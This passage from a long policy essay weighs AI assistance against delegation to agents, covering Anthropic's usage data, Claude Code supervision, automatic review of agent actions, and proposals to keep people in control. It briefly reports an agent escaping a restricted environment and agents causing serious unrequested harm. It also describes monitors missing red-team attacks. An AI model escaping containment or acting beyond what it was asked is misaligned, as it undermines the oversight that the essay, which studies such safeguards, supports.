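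Differences between models don't explain this gap. When Anthropic compared only sessions that used its Sonnet model, Claude Code users still gave the AI more autonomy, by 0.26 points. The product may not explain the whole gap either, because people who choose a programming agent to write a blog post are probably more inclined to delegate than most. Still, the comparison suggests that moving to an agent can reduce a person's part in a task even when the underlying model doesn't improve.

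### Business use

Firms that build Claude into their own software use it in a more automated way. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Finds Businesses Are Mainly Using AI to Automate Work* (2025) gave the automated share of their use as 77% in the September 2025 edition, and it was about three-quarters in the November data. Typical jobs included writing sales emails and processing invoices. By February 2026, the share of automated work that was sales outreach had at least doubled, as had the share that was monitoring markets and proposing trades.

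But Anthropic sees only one request and one reply at a time in this traffic, so nearly everything looks like delegation. Anthropic doesn't know, for example, whether a clerk at the customer's office reads every invoice afterwards. The data can also overstate human involvement, since a request may contain text that a person wrote long before and never looked at again.

The February data also show a sharp fall in automation in business traffic, but only a slight rise in augmentation. The shares must add up to 100%, so many more requests must have fitted neither category. By then Claude Code made up a large part of this traffic, and it splits each job into many small requests, so the fall in automation may reflect how the agent works more than any new caution among firms.

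### How experienced users supervise an agent

A programmer using Claude Code can approve its actions one at a time or let it carry on. For Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), the company compared new users with experienced ones in data up to early 2026. People with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent work without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions. Among those who had reached 750 sessions, the figure was over 40%. The experienced users also interrupted more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for people with around ten sessions. (A turn is a stretch of work between the agent starting and stopping.)

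Anthropic interprets the data to mean that people get better at supervising agents with practice. Someone who approves every step has little reason to interrupt, whereas an experienced user lets the agent work and steps in when something looks wrong. Some evidence supports this. People most often interrupted to supply missing technical information or a correction (32% of cases). Among Anthropic's staff, the success rate on the hardest tasks doubled between August and December 2025, while interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session.

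Another interpretation is that people were watching less. Even experienced users did not interrupt 91% of turns, and the data can't show whether they were following those turns. If corrections made up a third of their interruptions too, they corrected the agent in about three turns out of 100. Another 17% of interruptions happened because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much, which is weak evidence of oversight. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reported that experienced users grant more freedom but "don't intervene much more often", a more sceptical account than Anthropic's.

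Business traffic also supports the sceptics' case. Some human involvement was visible in 87% of agents' actions on the simplest tasks, but in only 67% on the most complex ones. People were therefore least involved in the work that is hardest to check. Both figures are probably too high, because the model that classified the actions sometimes recorded human involvement where there was none. Anthropic points out that approving each step becomes impractical when there are hundreds, which is true but does little to ease the concern.

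The two groups also differ in more than experience. The study followed people who had signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone with 750 sessions by the time Anthropic published it in February must have averaged about five a day. These heavy users probably liked the agent from the start and gave it harder jobs, which would need more interruptions. Anthropic didn't measure whether people interrupt the turns that are going wrong, which one would need to know to choose between the two interpretations. It cautions that software is unusually easy to test, so supervision may develop differently where checking the work takes as much expertise as doing it.

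Anthropic found that models could already do more alone than people let them. The longest one in a thousand turns grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and early January 2026, with no jump when new models came out. These turns then became somewhat shorter, and the typical turn stayed at about 45 seconds throughout. If trust and habit are holding delegation back, it could increase quickly even without better models.

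### Automatic review becomes the default

In August 2026, Anthropic made automatic review the default for new Claude Code sessions on most of its subscription plans. An AI check now allows or blocks the agent's actions, so the user no longer has to approve them one by one. According to an October update to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), the company was about to do the same in most of its other apps. Before the change in Claude Code, users approved 97% of permission prompts, and a quarter of sessions already started with the prompts switched off.

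However, the same users rejected 39% of the plans that Claude proposed. Plans are easier to form an opinion about than technical commands, and users see far fewer plans. They seem to have paid attention to the plans but stopped reading the requests to approve each step.

Anthropic had a research firm recruit 1,053 paid testers for a coding study to compare people with the automatic check. Partway through, one harmless prompt was replaced with an obviously dangerous command. The testers rejected 13.6% of these commands, while the automatic check blocked 89% of them.

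| | Automatic check blocked the command | Automatic check allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| Tester rejected it | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 |

Using both would have stopped 943 of the commands (89.6%), compared with 937 (89.0%) for the automatic check alone. The testers also got worse over time, rejecting about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% once they had seen 50 or more prompts.

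The testers were not working on their own projects and would have lost nothing if the command had run, so programmers at work might do better. Anthropic also examined real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. It found serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those with automatic review. But users had chosen which kind of review to use, a model graded the harm, and unflagged sessions were left out. Apollo Research, an outside firm, attacked the automatic review with invented examples of bad behaviour, and it still missed 7% of them after Anthropic had strengthened it.

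Anthropic also has a commercial reason to prefer automatic review, since it lets agents run for longer, and business customers who use it submit about 25% more code changes. Still, the evidence that automatic review beats the old prompts is quite strong. The evidence that it beats human review in general is much weaker, because Anthropic compared it with prompts that users had largely stopped reading, and nobody in the study got fewer, better-chosen questions. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems.

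The new default also makes later data harder to interpret. Until August, people had to choose to let Claude Code work unsupervised. Now many will do so because they never changed a setting, so a rise in unsupervised use will no longer show that people trust the agent more.

### Inside firms that use agents

Anthropic's workforce is an extreme case of delegation. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) reports that by August 2026, agents there were working six hours for every hour that employees worked. *An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that agents spent 80% of their session time waiting for a person. If people had answered instantly, the sessions would have taken a fifth as long, so a firm might be tempted to stop asking them.

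The staff are clearly still needed, but they can't keep up with the work they are responsible for. Even employees outside technical jobs would need half their working week to read everything their agents write. The share of sessions that employees spent managing agents, rather than doing the work themselves, rose from 10% to 22%. *Anthropic and the changing nature of work* (Hochstein, 2026) notes that the study doesn't discuss whether keeping agents busy matters to the business. It may not matter much, since an idle agent costs far less than an idle person, and someone may be thinking during some of the waiting time.

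Personal agents have also spread beyond programmers to staff in nontechnical jobs, whose agents watch their email and calendars, send them to-do lists and brief them before meetings. An assistant that summarises an inbox leaves the decisions to its user but selects which messages the user hears about, and few people would reread the whole inbox to check.

Anthropic has mostly moved people to other work when AI took over what they did. One team that wrote short texts for the company's website handed the writing to AI in the spring of 2026, and its members went on to write prompts and tests for Claude. But the share of juniors among technical staff fell from 21% in early 2025 to 14%, and their share of technical hires fell from 27% to 9%.

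*Working with AI* (Anthropic, 2026) reports something similar from 66 interviews at 58 companies that use Claude. Interviewees described few layoffs but less hiring, though the interviews don't include the people who were never hired. The most valuable uses of AI often involved reorganising jobs around it. Cawley (2026), in *The underlying approach was to shift people's jobs toward the tasks*, quotes a description of this approach as moving people towards work that AI "can't yet accomplish". This counts as augmentation as long as there is enough of that work.

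Outside Anthropic, the move to delegation has been more uneven. Anthropic's *The 2026 State of AI Agents Report*, a survey of firms, found that 57% used agents for work with several stages, but only 16% used them for processes that run across teams or from start to finish. VentureBeat's *Anthropic says Claude Code transformed programming* reports that an Anthropic executive told customers that excitement about business agents in 2025 had been "mostly premature" and that many trials had never gone into regular use. The autonomy study cites a 2025 survey by Pan and others, which found that the agents firms used in practice tended to be simple and supervised by people.

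Delegation to AI agents has gone much further in programming than in other work. In the autonomy study, programming accounted for nearly half of the actions that agents took through Anthropic's programming interface, and no other field accounted for more than a few percent. Anthropic also reported, in its study of expertise among Claude Code users, that the share of projects with signs of agent activity on the code-sharing site GitHub had more than doubled since late 2025. That figure includes other companies' customers. Kerner's survey of engineers also supports this, since nearly half worked at organisations that let agents review their own code.

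### Whether assistance is a passing phase

The best evidence that assistance will last comes from long-term Claude users. In February 2026, people who had signed up at least six months earlier were more likely than newer users to work through a task with Claude, and much less likely to hand it over whole. Their conversations also succeeded more often, by about four percentage points after Anthropic controlled for task, model and country. In the June edition of Anthropic's report, conversations about the tasks of the better-paid occupations had 1.53 times as many turns as those about the worst-paid, and Claude wrote 1.34 times as much in each turn. So, at least in valuable work, people did more where Claude also did more.

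This evidence comes mostly from chat, though, and people who want to delegate can switch to an agent. The long-standing users are also a selected group, because people who found Claude useless have left. In Claude Code, more experienced users delegated more. A programmer might well debate a design with Claude and then leave an agent to build it.

Anthropic linked about 9,700 survey responses to the respondents' use of Claude. Over a third of respondents expected AI to be able to do most or nearly all of their work tasks within a year. Those who delegated most were the most optimistic about their pay and job security. Only 10% thought they were likely to lose their own job in the next year, but more than a third put a junior colleague's chance of losing theirs above 60%. The respondents were Claude users who chose to answer, 30% in computing or mathematical jobs and only 12% women, so they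 are a poor guide to what workers in general expect.

Nearly all of these figures come from Anthropic, which sells the product they describe. Axios' *Anthropic study says job impact is more evolution than apocalypse* (2026) pointed out that the company has an interest in portraying its technology as revolutionary. The company also gains from reassuring customers that people will still matter, so its interests could bias the results in either direction. Its figures on junior hiring and unread output are more believable because they make no one look good.

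Counting conversations also misses workers who have been replaced, and better sampling wouldn't fix this. When a firm automates a clerk's job completely, the clerk's conversations with Claude stop. If the remaining staff keep collaborating with Claude as before, the augmentation share in chat could stay above half even as fewer people have work to augment.

The data fit the view that delegation is replacing assistance in programming, where agents work well and results are easy to test. They don't show this for most other work, and in chat they show no clear trend. To learn more, researchers would have to measure how often the person's contribution changes the result. The approval experiment did this for one small step in programming. In six of 1,053 cases, testers stopped something the automatic check had missed.

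## Attempts to prolong the period in which people contribute

Programmers already hand whole tasks to agents, and many people who favour augmentation expect other workers to do the same eventually. Drago and Laine concede in *The Intelligence Curse* that agents may be the most competitive kind of AI in the long run, and that tools for people are not a permanent solution. They still want to prolong the period in which AI complements human workers, because people could use the extra years to win political protection and a share in the ownership of AI.

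### Drago and Laine's two-stage plan

In the first stage, developers build AI that works best with a person. An agent combines several abilities, such as choosing goals, understanding a situation, planning and acting, but a company doesn't have to put them all into one system. It could build software that plans very well and leave the goals and actions to a person. Drago and Laine also want people and AI to communicate faster, through better screens or devices that read brain signals. If a person could direct an AI in seconds, firms would save less time by leaving the person out.

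Drago and Laine (2025), in *The Use of Knowledge in (AGI) Society*, expect such tools to compete because a lot of useful knowledge never reaches a company's servers. They take this idea from the economist Friedrich Hayek, who argued that no central planner could gather the scattered knowledge an economy depends on. For example, someone whose neighbours keep wishing for a coffee shop knows about demand that a large corporation could miss. Drago's company is trying to build personal models based on this idea.

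Drago and Laine also favour cheap models that people can run and adapt themselves, because an AI that could do most of a skilled job for $20,000 a year would be a bargain for an employer but too expensive for most employees.

Drago and Laine think extra time would help because political change is slow. If AI automated most work within a single election cycle, voters might have no chance to respond. Drago and Laine compare this to Russia after communism, where a rapid economic transition let a few oligarchs take over much of the country's wealth.

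In the second stage, people's own labour has lost most of its value, and each person owns AI agents that know that person's tastes and judgement in detail. The agents earn money for their owner, and the state taxes that income, so the state still depends on its citizens. Drago and Laine compare the owner to a chief executive, who matters to a company even if other employees are better at each part of the job. They would also ban AI systems from owning assets or sitting on company boards, and would do so now, before firms want AI board members.

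A few more years of work would not give most people much to own. Someone who earns $50,000 a year and saves a fifth of it for five years has $50,000, ignoring investment growth. At a return of 5%, that would bring in $2,500 a year, a twentieth of the old salary. Replacing the whole salary would take a million dollars, which would take a century to save at that rate. Returns might be much higher in an economy that AI was making richer, but people who started with more would gain most from them. The second stage therefore depends on what people do politically during the first. Drago and Laine suggest, for example, that a public fund could own part of highly automated companies and pay citizens directly.

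### Whether better tools would buy time

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, doubts that helping workers compete with AI is a good use of effort. In *The best approaches for mitigating "the intelligence curse" (or gradual disempowerment)* (2025), he argues that companies can already make a great deal of money by making workers more productive, so a few more people working on this to preserve human influence would hardly change the outcome. He adds that such tools might speed up AI progress, and so barely lengthen the period in which people contribute.

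The earlier wage example can illustrate this. Suppose the AI alone produces 120 a day and improves by 20 each year, while a person and the AI together produce 200, which for simplicity stays fixed. The AI catches up in four years. A better tool that raises the pair's output to 220 would extend this to five years. But if sales of the tool pay for research that lets the AI improve by 25 a year, it still catches up in four years.

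Greenblatt disagreed with Drago and Laine about Cursor, a programming tool whose maker was then the fastest-growing AI start-up. Drago and Laine saw its success as evidence that people would pay for products that kept a human in charge. Greenblatt did not think Cursor helped at all. Programming has since become the field where people delegate most to agents, which supports Greenblatt's view. But this doesn't show that Cursor caused the change, since code is easy to test and agents would probably have done well at programming anyway.

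Laine replied under the post that technology depends more on people's choices than Greenblatt assumes. Laine guessed that culture and path dependence (earlier choices shaping later ones) account for about 50% of the race to build autonomous agents, rather than 5%. Laine also thinks computers would be much harder to use today if Steve Jobs had never lived. Another commenter disagreed, arguing that the race no longer looked like an accident of history after the huge growth in computing power. This commenter also thought full automation would unlock more than 99% of AI's value, because real work is full of rare cases that a less capable system can't handle.

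Nobody measured either of these percentages, but companies do sometimes change their aims. In October 2025 OpenAI set a goal of building a fully autonomous AI researcher by March 2028. The Decoder's *OpenAI says entirely automating everything is not the future we want* reports a more cautious message from a few months later, when chief executive Sam Altman and chief scientist Jakub Pachocki said they expected AI to do a significant part of the company's research by that date "in tandem with our own researchers". This supports Laine if OpenAI changed what it wanted, but it may only have changed its forecast, and The Decoder doesn't say which.

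Laine and Greenblatt agree that better tools matter less if takeoff is fast, meaning that AI goes very quickly from roughly human ability to far beyond it. Laine argues that extra time would help people understand the problem better, though this would matter little if everything happened within months. It would also give people more wealth and influence when the fastest changes began. Laine thinks a fast takeoff would reduce this second benefit less, because powerful AI would let people achieve much more in their last year of useful work.

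The essay *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* suggests that most of this work can wait, because people would lose influence slowly enough to study the problem as it appeared and use better AI to respond. This is a reasonable argument against planning in detail for institutions that nobody can yet imagine, but a weaker one against acting while people still have leverage. In the simulation by Kulveit and colleagues, wages keep rising until shortly before they collapse, so the clearest warning might come when workers have little time left to use their bargaining power.

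### An AI representative for each person

Greenblatt would rather give everyone an AI representative, a system loyal to one person that advises them and acts on their instructions. It could invest someone's savings as skilfully as a rich person's advisers do, and warn them if shareholders were losing control of a company or voters were losing control of a government. People would not need to be productive to benefit, because the representative would help them use the votes, savings and legal rights they already have, ideally before those lose their value.

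For this to work, people must be able to get a representative that isn't secretly loyal to the company that made it. Greenblatt would therefore require AI companies to let outsiders customise their models in depth, including by retraining them. Inspectors would check that companies allowed this, or secure third parties would hold copies of the models and provide the service. Many firms could then compete to offer the most loyal version. Some countries have similarly required owners of telephone networks to open them to rival services.

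A right to customise AI models might ease the conflict between having many suppliers and being able to stop a dangerous model. The AI company would not have to publish the model for anyone to download, and somebody could still refuse to help a customer make a biological weapon. One commenter objected that AI companies gain power from their profits and from having better models than the public, and that a right to customise solves neither problem. Others replied that competition among customising firms could reduce those profits, and that people could use models that would be too dangerous to release openly.

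*Gradual Disempowerment* recommends AI representatives, and its lead author, Kulveit, supports them. But Kulveit (2025) argues in *Individual AI representatives don't solve Gradual Disempowerment* that companies and governments would have better ones. Someone who sues a large company today faces more expensive lawyers, but those lawyers are still human, and a clever opponent can outwit them. If both sides rely on AI, the company can buy far more computing power. Its AI systems can also share information and work towards one goal, while millions of personal representatives serve people who want different things.

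How much this matters depends on how much extra computing power improves an AI representative. If a cheap representative can find nearly every good argument in a tenancy dispute, the landlord gains little by paying for a better one. If each tenfold increase in spending reveals moves that the cheaper system misses, the tenant will keep losing. Drago and Laine know of no general reason to expect either. Kulveit's research group tried to study how AI systems of unequal ability bargain with each other, but had to cut almost all of the work for lack of money.

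Another commenter asked what a representative could do for a manual worker who had nothing left to bargain with because robots did everything better. The commenter expected large firms to get more out of AI than ordinary people would until AI became so good that the user's skill didn't matter, and thought most people would have lost their influence by then. Someone replied that powerful people compete with each other, and that some of them would want ordinary people on their side.

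Kulveit concludes that people also need something like a state committed to giving its citizens more power. One reader went further and proposed a public system that assigns every citizen an equally powerful AI and has these AIs debate under fixed rules, like an enormous parliament. Under either proposal, AI representatives might preserve some control for people, but they would not prolong the period in which people contribute. They would also depend on a government that still had some reason to provide them.

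### Rules about who does the work

Governments could also change how much an employer gains by letting a worker go. In one case from the wage example, a person and an AI together produce 220 a day, and the AI alone produces 180. The person's wage is half the difference, or 20. The table shows how three policies would change that wage if the employer still hired the person.

| Policy | Person and AI, after tax | AI alone, after tax | Wage | Employer keeps | Tax collected |
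|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 220 | 180 | 20 | 200 | 0 |
| A qualified person must approve the work | 220 | 0 | 110 | 110 | 0 |
| 10% tax on all AI revenue | 198 | 162 | 18 | 180 | 22 |
| 10% tax only if the AI works alone | 220 | 162 | 29 | 191 | 0 |

**Required human oversight.** If the law barred firms from selling the work without a person's approval, the AI alone would be worthless to the employer. The wage would rise to 110 if only one person were qualified to approve the work, but if thousands were, competition among them might push it close to nothing. A professional body could limit the number of people who qualify, but customers would then face higher prices and longer waits.

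Such a law guarantees that a person is present, whether or not they contribute anything. An employer who only needs a signature has an incentive to hire whoever signs fastest. The European Union's AI Act will require human oversight of AI systems it classes as high-risk. But *When Not to Automate* (Rodríguez Arias, Chouliaras and de la Chica, 2026) cites researchers who warn that formal oversight does not guarantee meaningful control if the system around the overseer is badly designed. A regulator could limit how many cases each reviewer handles, or plant mistakes to see whether reviewers find them. Both would make review more useful but more expensive.

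**Taxes on AI revenue.** A tax on all AI revenue slightly lowers the wage in the example, because it shrinks the gap between what the pair earns and what the AI earns alone by a tenth. A tax that applies only when the AI works alone raises the wage from 20 to 29. But if the employer keeps the person to avoid this tax, the government collects nothing and must find money elsewhere to support people who have already lost their jobs. The employer could also avoid the tax by having somebody sit beside the AI, so tax inspectors would have to judge whether that person was really contributing.

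In April 2026 OpenAI published 13 pages of policy ideas that emphasised redistribution. According to The Rundown AI's *Sam Altman's new 'social contract' for AI*, they included taxes on AI profits, a wealth fund and a four-day working week. Brave New Coin's *OpenAI calls for New Deal scale policy overhaul* says the fund would give every American citizen a direct financial stake. Redistribution would protect people's incomes, and people with other income can hold out for better pay, but it would not make anyone's work more necessary. A government that relied on AI companies for its revenue might also come to resemble an oil state.

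Fortune's *Sam Altman says AI superintelligence is so big* (2026) quotes Nathan Calvin of Encode AI, an advocacy group, who thought OpenAI's document was better than its earlier ones and liked its suggestions about auditing and incident reporting. Calvin also pointed out that OpenAI executives were leading lobbying efforts through a political fund that favours the AI industry.

**Liability for unverified output.** A government could make firms pay for the harm their AI causes, especially if nobody checked the work. Firms that bear the whole loss have more reason to check, but they don't have to use people to do it. In the earlier example, the AI gets 1% of jobs wrong, each mistake costs 10,000, and a human review costs 20 and catches half the mistakes. The review prevents an average of 50 in losses per job, for a net gain of 30. An automatic check that costs 1 and catches 40% of mistakes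 prevents an average of 40, for a net gain of 39.

A firm that could use only one of them would choose the automatic check. Adding a person is worthwhile only if they catch enough of the mistakes the check misses, which still cost 60 per job. If a person would catch half of these, the review saves another 30 and is worth its price. If a person would catch only a tenth, it saves 6 and the firm will do without it. Liability therefore gives firms a reason to pay for human review only as long as people catch enough mistakes that AI checks miss. Liability would help people control AI more reliably than it would keep them employed.

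Liability works badly when nobody can prove which decision caused the harm. A government could require small firms, which couldn't pay for a disaster themselves, to have insurance, as many governments require of drivers. If firms are liable only for work that nobody checked, some will put their effort into proving that a check took place.

**Slower automation.** Korinek and Suh also calculated the rate of automation that would maximise wages. In the passage Nottingham quotes, they find that slowing automation could bring workers significant gains, but with the same growing loss of output as reserving jobs for people.

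In the toy economy of ten workers, 90 machines and 100 tasks, the output lost by reserving tasks for people grows as more machines become possible. If the government reserves the last eleven tasks for people, pay stays at nine times its starting level instead of falling back to where it began. Output is also nine times its starting level, when it could have been ten. With 190 machines, output could be 20 times its starting level, and with 990 it could be 100 times, but the reserved tasks would hold it at nine. Nobody would build the extra machines, since they would stand idle, so people might not notice the output they were giving up.

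The government could allow more automation as machines became more plentiful. With 190 machines, it could let firms automate 94% of tasks, and both pay and output would be almost 17 times their starting level. But it would have to know roughly how many machines there were and stop just short of the level of automation at which pay would collapse, while the owners of idle machines lobbied it to go further.

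### Why limits tend to be temporary

Kulveit and colleagues recommend several measures of this kind, including required human oversight of critical decisions and progressive taxes on AI revenue, though they expect competition to make most limits temporary. The toy economy suggests that pressure to drop the limits would grow even in a country with no rivals. With each improvement in AI, the country gives up more output by keeping a limit. Meanwhile, the workers and voters who would have to defend the limit lose the bargaining power that might have let them do so.

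A limit on AI in one part of society also doesn't restrict it in the others. A law might require judges to be human, but AI systems could still write the news that shapes opinion about that law, and companies could spend their profits from AI in other industries on getting it repealed. Limits also don't give people new ways to influence events, so Kulveit and colleagues combine them with proposals for faster and more representative democratic institutions.

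Drago and Laine think a measure can be worthwhile without being permanent, because if people reach a more automated economy with a working democracy, they will know more than they do now and have better AI to help them. By this standard, a temporary measure succeeds if people use the time to build something that will still work without it. For example, a ten-year rule that keeps surgeons operating does little for human influence if surgeons have no more say over their hospitals when it expires than they did before.

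### A protocol for when not to automate

Firms can also decide on their own to keep people. In July 2026, Rodríguez Arias and colleagues, who work at the AI laboratory of the Spanish bank Santander, published a procedure for making such decisions. They think the usual calculation of costs and savings leaves out slow damage to the firm itself.

In Rodríguez Arias and colleagues' procedure, a person keeps a job if automating it would save less than 15%. Otherwise the firm gives the job four scores from 0 to 1, for the unwritten know-how the firm would lose, how much worse it would cope with failures, the risk that regulators will require a person, and the trust it would lose among customers and staff. If the score for know-how or failures is 0.70 or more, a person keeps the job. If the score for regulation is that high, AI does the work and a person supervises, and if the score for trust is,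 AI assists and a person decides. If all four scores are below 0.70, a person still supervises the AI when their weighted average is 0.60 or more.

They applied this to four invented office jobs. Automation would cut costs by 50% in each, so a firm that considered only costs would automate all four. A dash means that an earlier score had already determined the result.

| Job | Know-how | Failures | Regulation | Trust | Decision |
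|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entering invoices | 0.00 | 0.23 | 0.07 | 0.13 | Automate |
| Sorting incidents by urgency | 0.08 | 0.82 | – | – | Keep the person |
| Coaching managers | 0.08 | 0.32 | 0.07 | 0.83 | AI assists |
| Reviewing system designs | 0.80 | – | – | – | Keep the person |

The protocol includes forecasts of how the scores will change. The default assumption is that AI becomes more reliable and the score for failures falls by 0.02 a year. The score for sorting incidents would then still be 0.72 after five years, so the firm would keep the person, but the score would drop below 0.70 shortly after the sixth year. The score for lost know-how rises by 0.03 a year, because people's knowledge fades once AI handles the routine cases.

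Some of the protocol's details would weaken the people it protects. When AI assists and a person decides, the firm is supposed to gradually capture the person's knowledge. This is how experts help train their own replacements, and a job's score falls as more of its know-how is written down. A process also triggers a warning when AI does at least 80% of the work, measured by time, but the firm can ignore the warning if the law requires a human in at least one step. In the example of a five-step loan process, AI does four steps alone and one under supervision. The automated share is exactly 80%, and no warning appears, even if the supervisor approves every loan without reading it.

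Experts at Santander's laboratory chose the weights and thresholds by consensus. They are comparing the protocol's decisions with the outcomes of past automation but have no results yet. Rodríguez Arias and colleagues admit that a firm could adjust the settings to justify cuts it had already decided to make, and they suggest requiring a record and approval for every change. The protocol would probably keep people in jobs where losing them would harm the bank. It gives no weight to workers' bargaining power or to most of the harm a bank might cause to others, so it can't replace a tax or a liability law.

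### A limit on how far AI may exceed people

All of these measures assume that AI's abilities will keep growing. In late 2026, some of the people building AI proposed limiting that growth. *Does intelligence need a hard cap?* (Newton, 2026) describes the idea as a leading topic in early October at The Curve, an annual conference where AI executives meet officials and non-profit leaders. On 30 November, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, published a version of the idea in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*.

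One proposal is for AI companies to agree on limits to how capable superintelligence, meaning AI far more able than people, may become relative to people. Companies could raise the limits as safety methods improved and people became more capable, but would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before passing each one. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that the first threshold would depend on whether people can still monitor what models do. OpenAI says it paused training and testing of its most capable models in September, after an agent escaped from a restricted environment, and that the pause put it at a disadvantage. It wants common rules so that cautious companies don't fall behind.

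Constantin also notes that Altman and Brockman don't say where the first limit should be, who would check that companies obeyed it, or what would happen to a company that didn't. In *People must remain in control of the future*, a short commentary on the proposal, Downes (2026) concludes that it amounts to having no limits. That is about right if each company decides for itself when the safeguards are good enough, but too harsh if an independent body decides.

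The proposed metric is perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts the next fragment of a text. A perplexity of 2 means the model is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing between two equally likely fragments. Researchers usually report its logarithm, called loss. According to The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026), OpenAI's models had a loss of about 0.99 at the time of GPT-3.5 and about 0.76 when they began to solve open mathematical problems. If these are natural logarithms, perplexity fell from about 2.7 to about 2.1.

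Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, considers perplexity a good candidate for one of several measures. He quotes a comment from someone at METR who prefers perplexity to a limit on computing power, because much of the recent acceleration comes from using computing power more efficiently. A company could make its models much better without using more computing power.

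Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic, welcomed the idea of shared limits on 4 December but saw drawbacks in basing them on loss. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) calls loss an excellent research tool. However, loss describes a model after its first stage of training, in which it learns to predict text. It leaves out reinforcement learning, the later stage in which developers reward a model for completing tasks. In an example the Rupture Brief takes from Kaplan's figures, two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o1, have almost the same loss, about 0.904, but score 127 and 142.5 on an index of general ability. Each company also measures loss on its own private code, so nobody can compare results across companies.

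Kaplan expects companies that face a limit on loss to do more reinforcement learning, which may be more dangerous. This objection matters particularly for augmentation because, if training on long tasks makes models behave more like agents, a limit on loss alone could push companies away from building well-informed advisers. Kaplan prefers placing outside evaluators inside the companies, which would also address the problem of companies grading themselves.

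A limit of this kind would do more for control than for human contribution. If people could still follow what the most capable systems were doing, they would have a better chance of stopping them. One commenter on Greenblatt's post argued similarly for limiting AI's intelligence, on the grounds that checking work is often easier than doing it. A program that takes ten hours to write might take one hour to check. At that rate, one person could review the work of ten people, but not the work of agents that write as much as a hundred programmers.

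But Altman and Brockman propose to limit how far AI may exceed people, so AI would have passed them before the limit applied. If AI needed only a tenth more cues than a surveyor to replace them, a limit of twice as many would not protect the surveyor's job. To preserve human contribution, companies would have to stop well short of such a limit in most kinds of work, which OpenAI is not proposing. A limit might still prolong the contribution of AI researchers, whose work AI could otherwise take over first.

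### The Manchester Compact

Britain's proposal appeared on the same day as OpenAI's. In *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026), Andy Burnham called on countries to agree that people must always retain control over AI systems. He wants the G20, a group of large economies that Britain will chair in 2027, to adopt a "Manchester Compact". *UK PM Burnham Puts Human Control of AI at Center* (EconoTimes, 2026) lists the compact's main elements as human intervention, incident reporting and independent safety checks.

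Independent checks and incident reports would supply some of what OpenAI's proposal lacks. If governments had to be told promptly about an agent that broke out of a test, they could act while it was still possible to find and stop it. A duty to allow human intervention is harder to interpret. The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026) reports that Britain's AI Security Institute sees "significant limitations" in current safety methods and no reliable proof that they will work on more powerful systems. Even if a country signed the compact and a company installed an off switch, people might be unable to tell when to use it.

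None of these elements would keep people at work. A company with no employees could comply if it reported its incidents, passed its inspections and let somebody shut its systems down. The compact also would not specify who that person should be. A few executives or officials could satisfy a rule that people must stay in charge by keeping control themselves, while everybody else lost influence in the way that Kulveit and colleagues describe.

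In *How the UK should push for safer AI*, Krasodomski (2026) argues that Britain can lead on such rules only if the United States and China take part. A commenter under Greenblatt's post argued more generally that governments can enforce most bans and pauses by force once they agree on them, so the difficulty is giving each government a reason to agree. Britain would have to offer that reason to the United States and China, which would give up the most.
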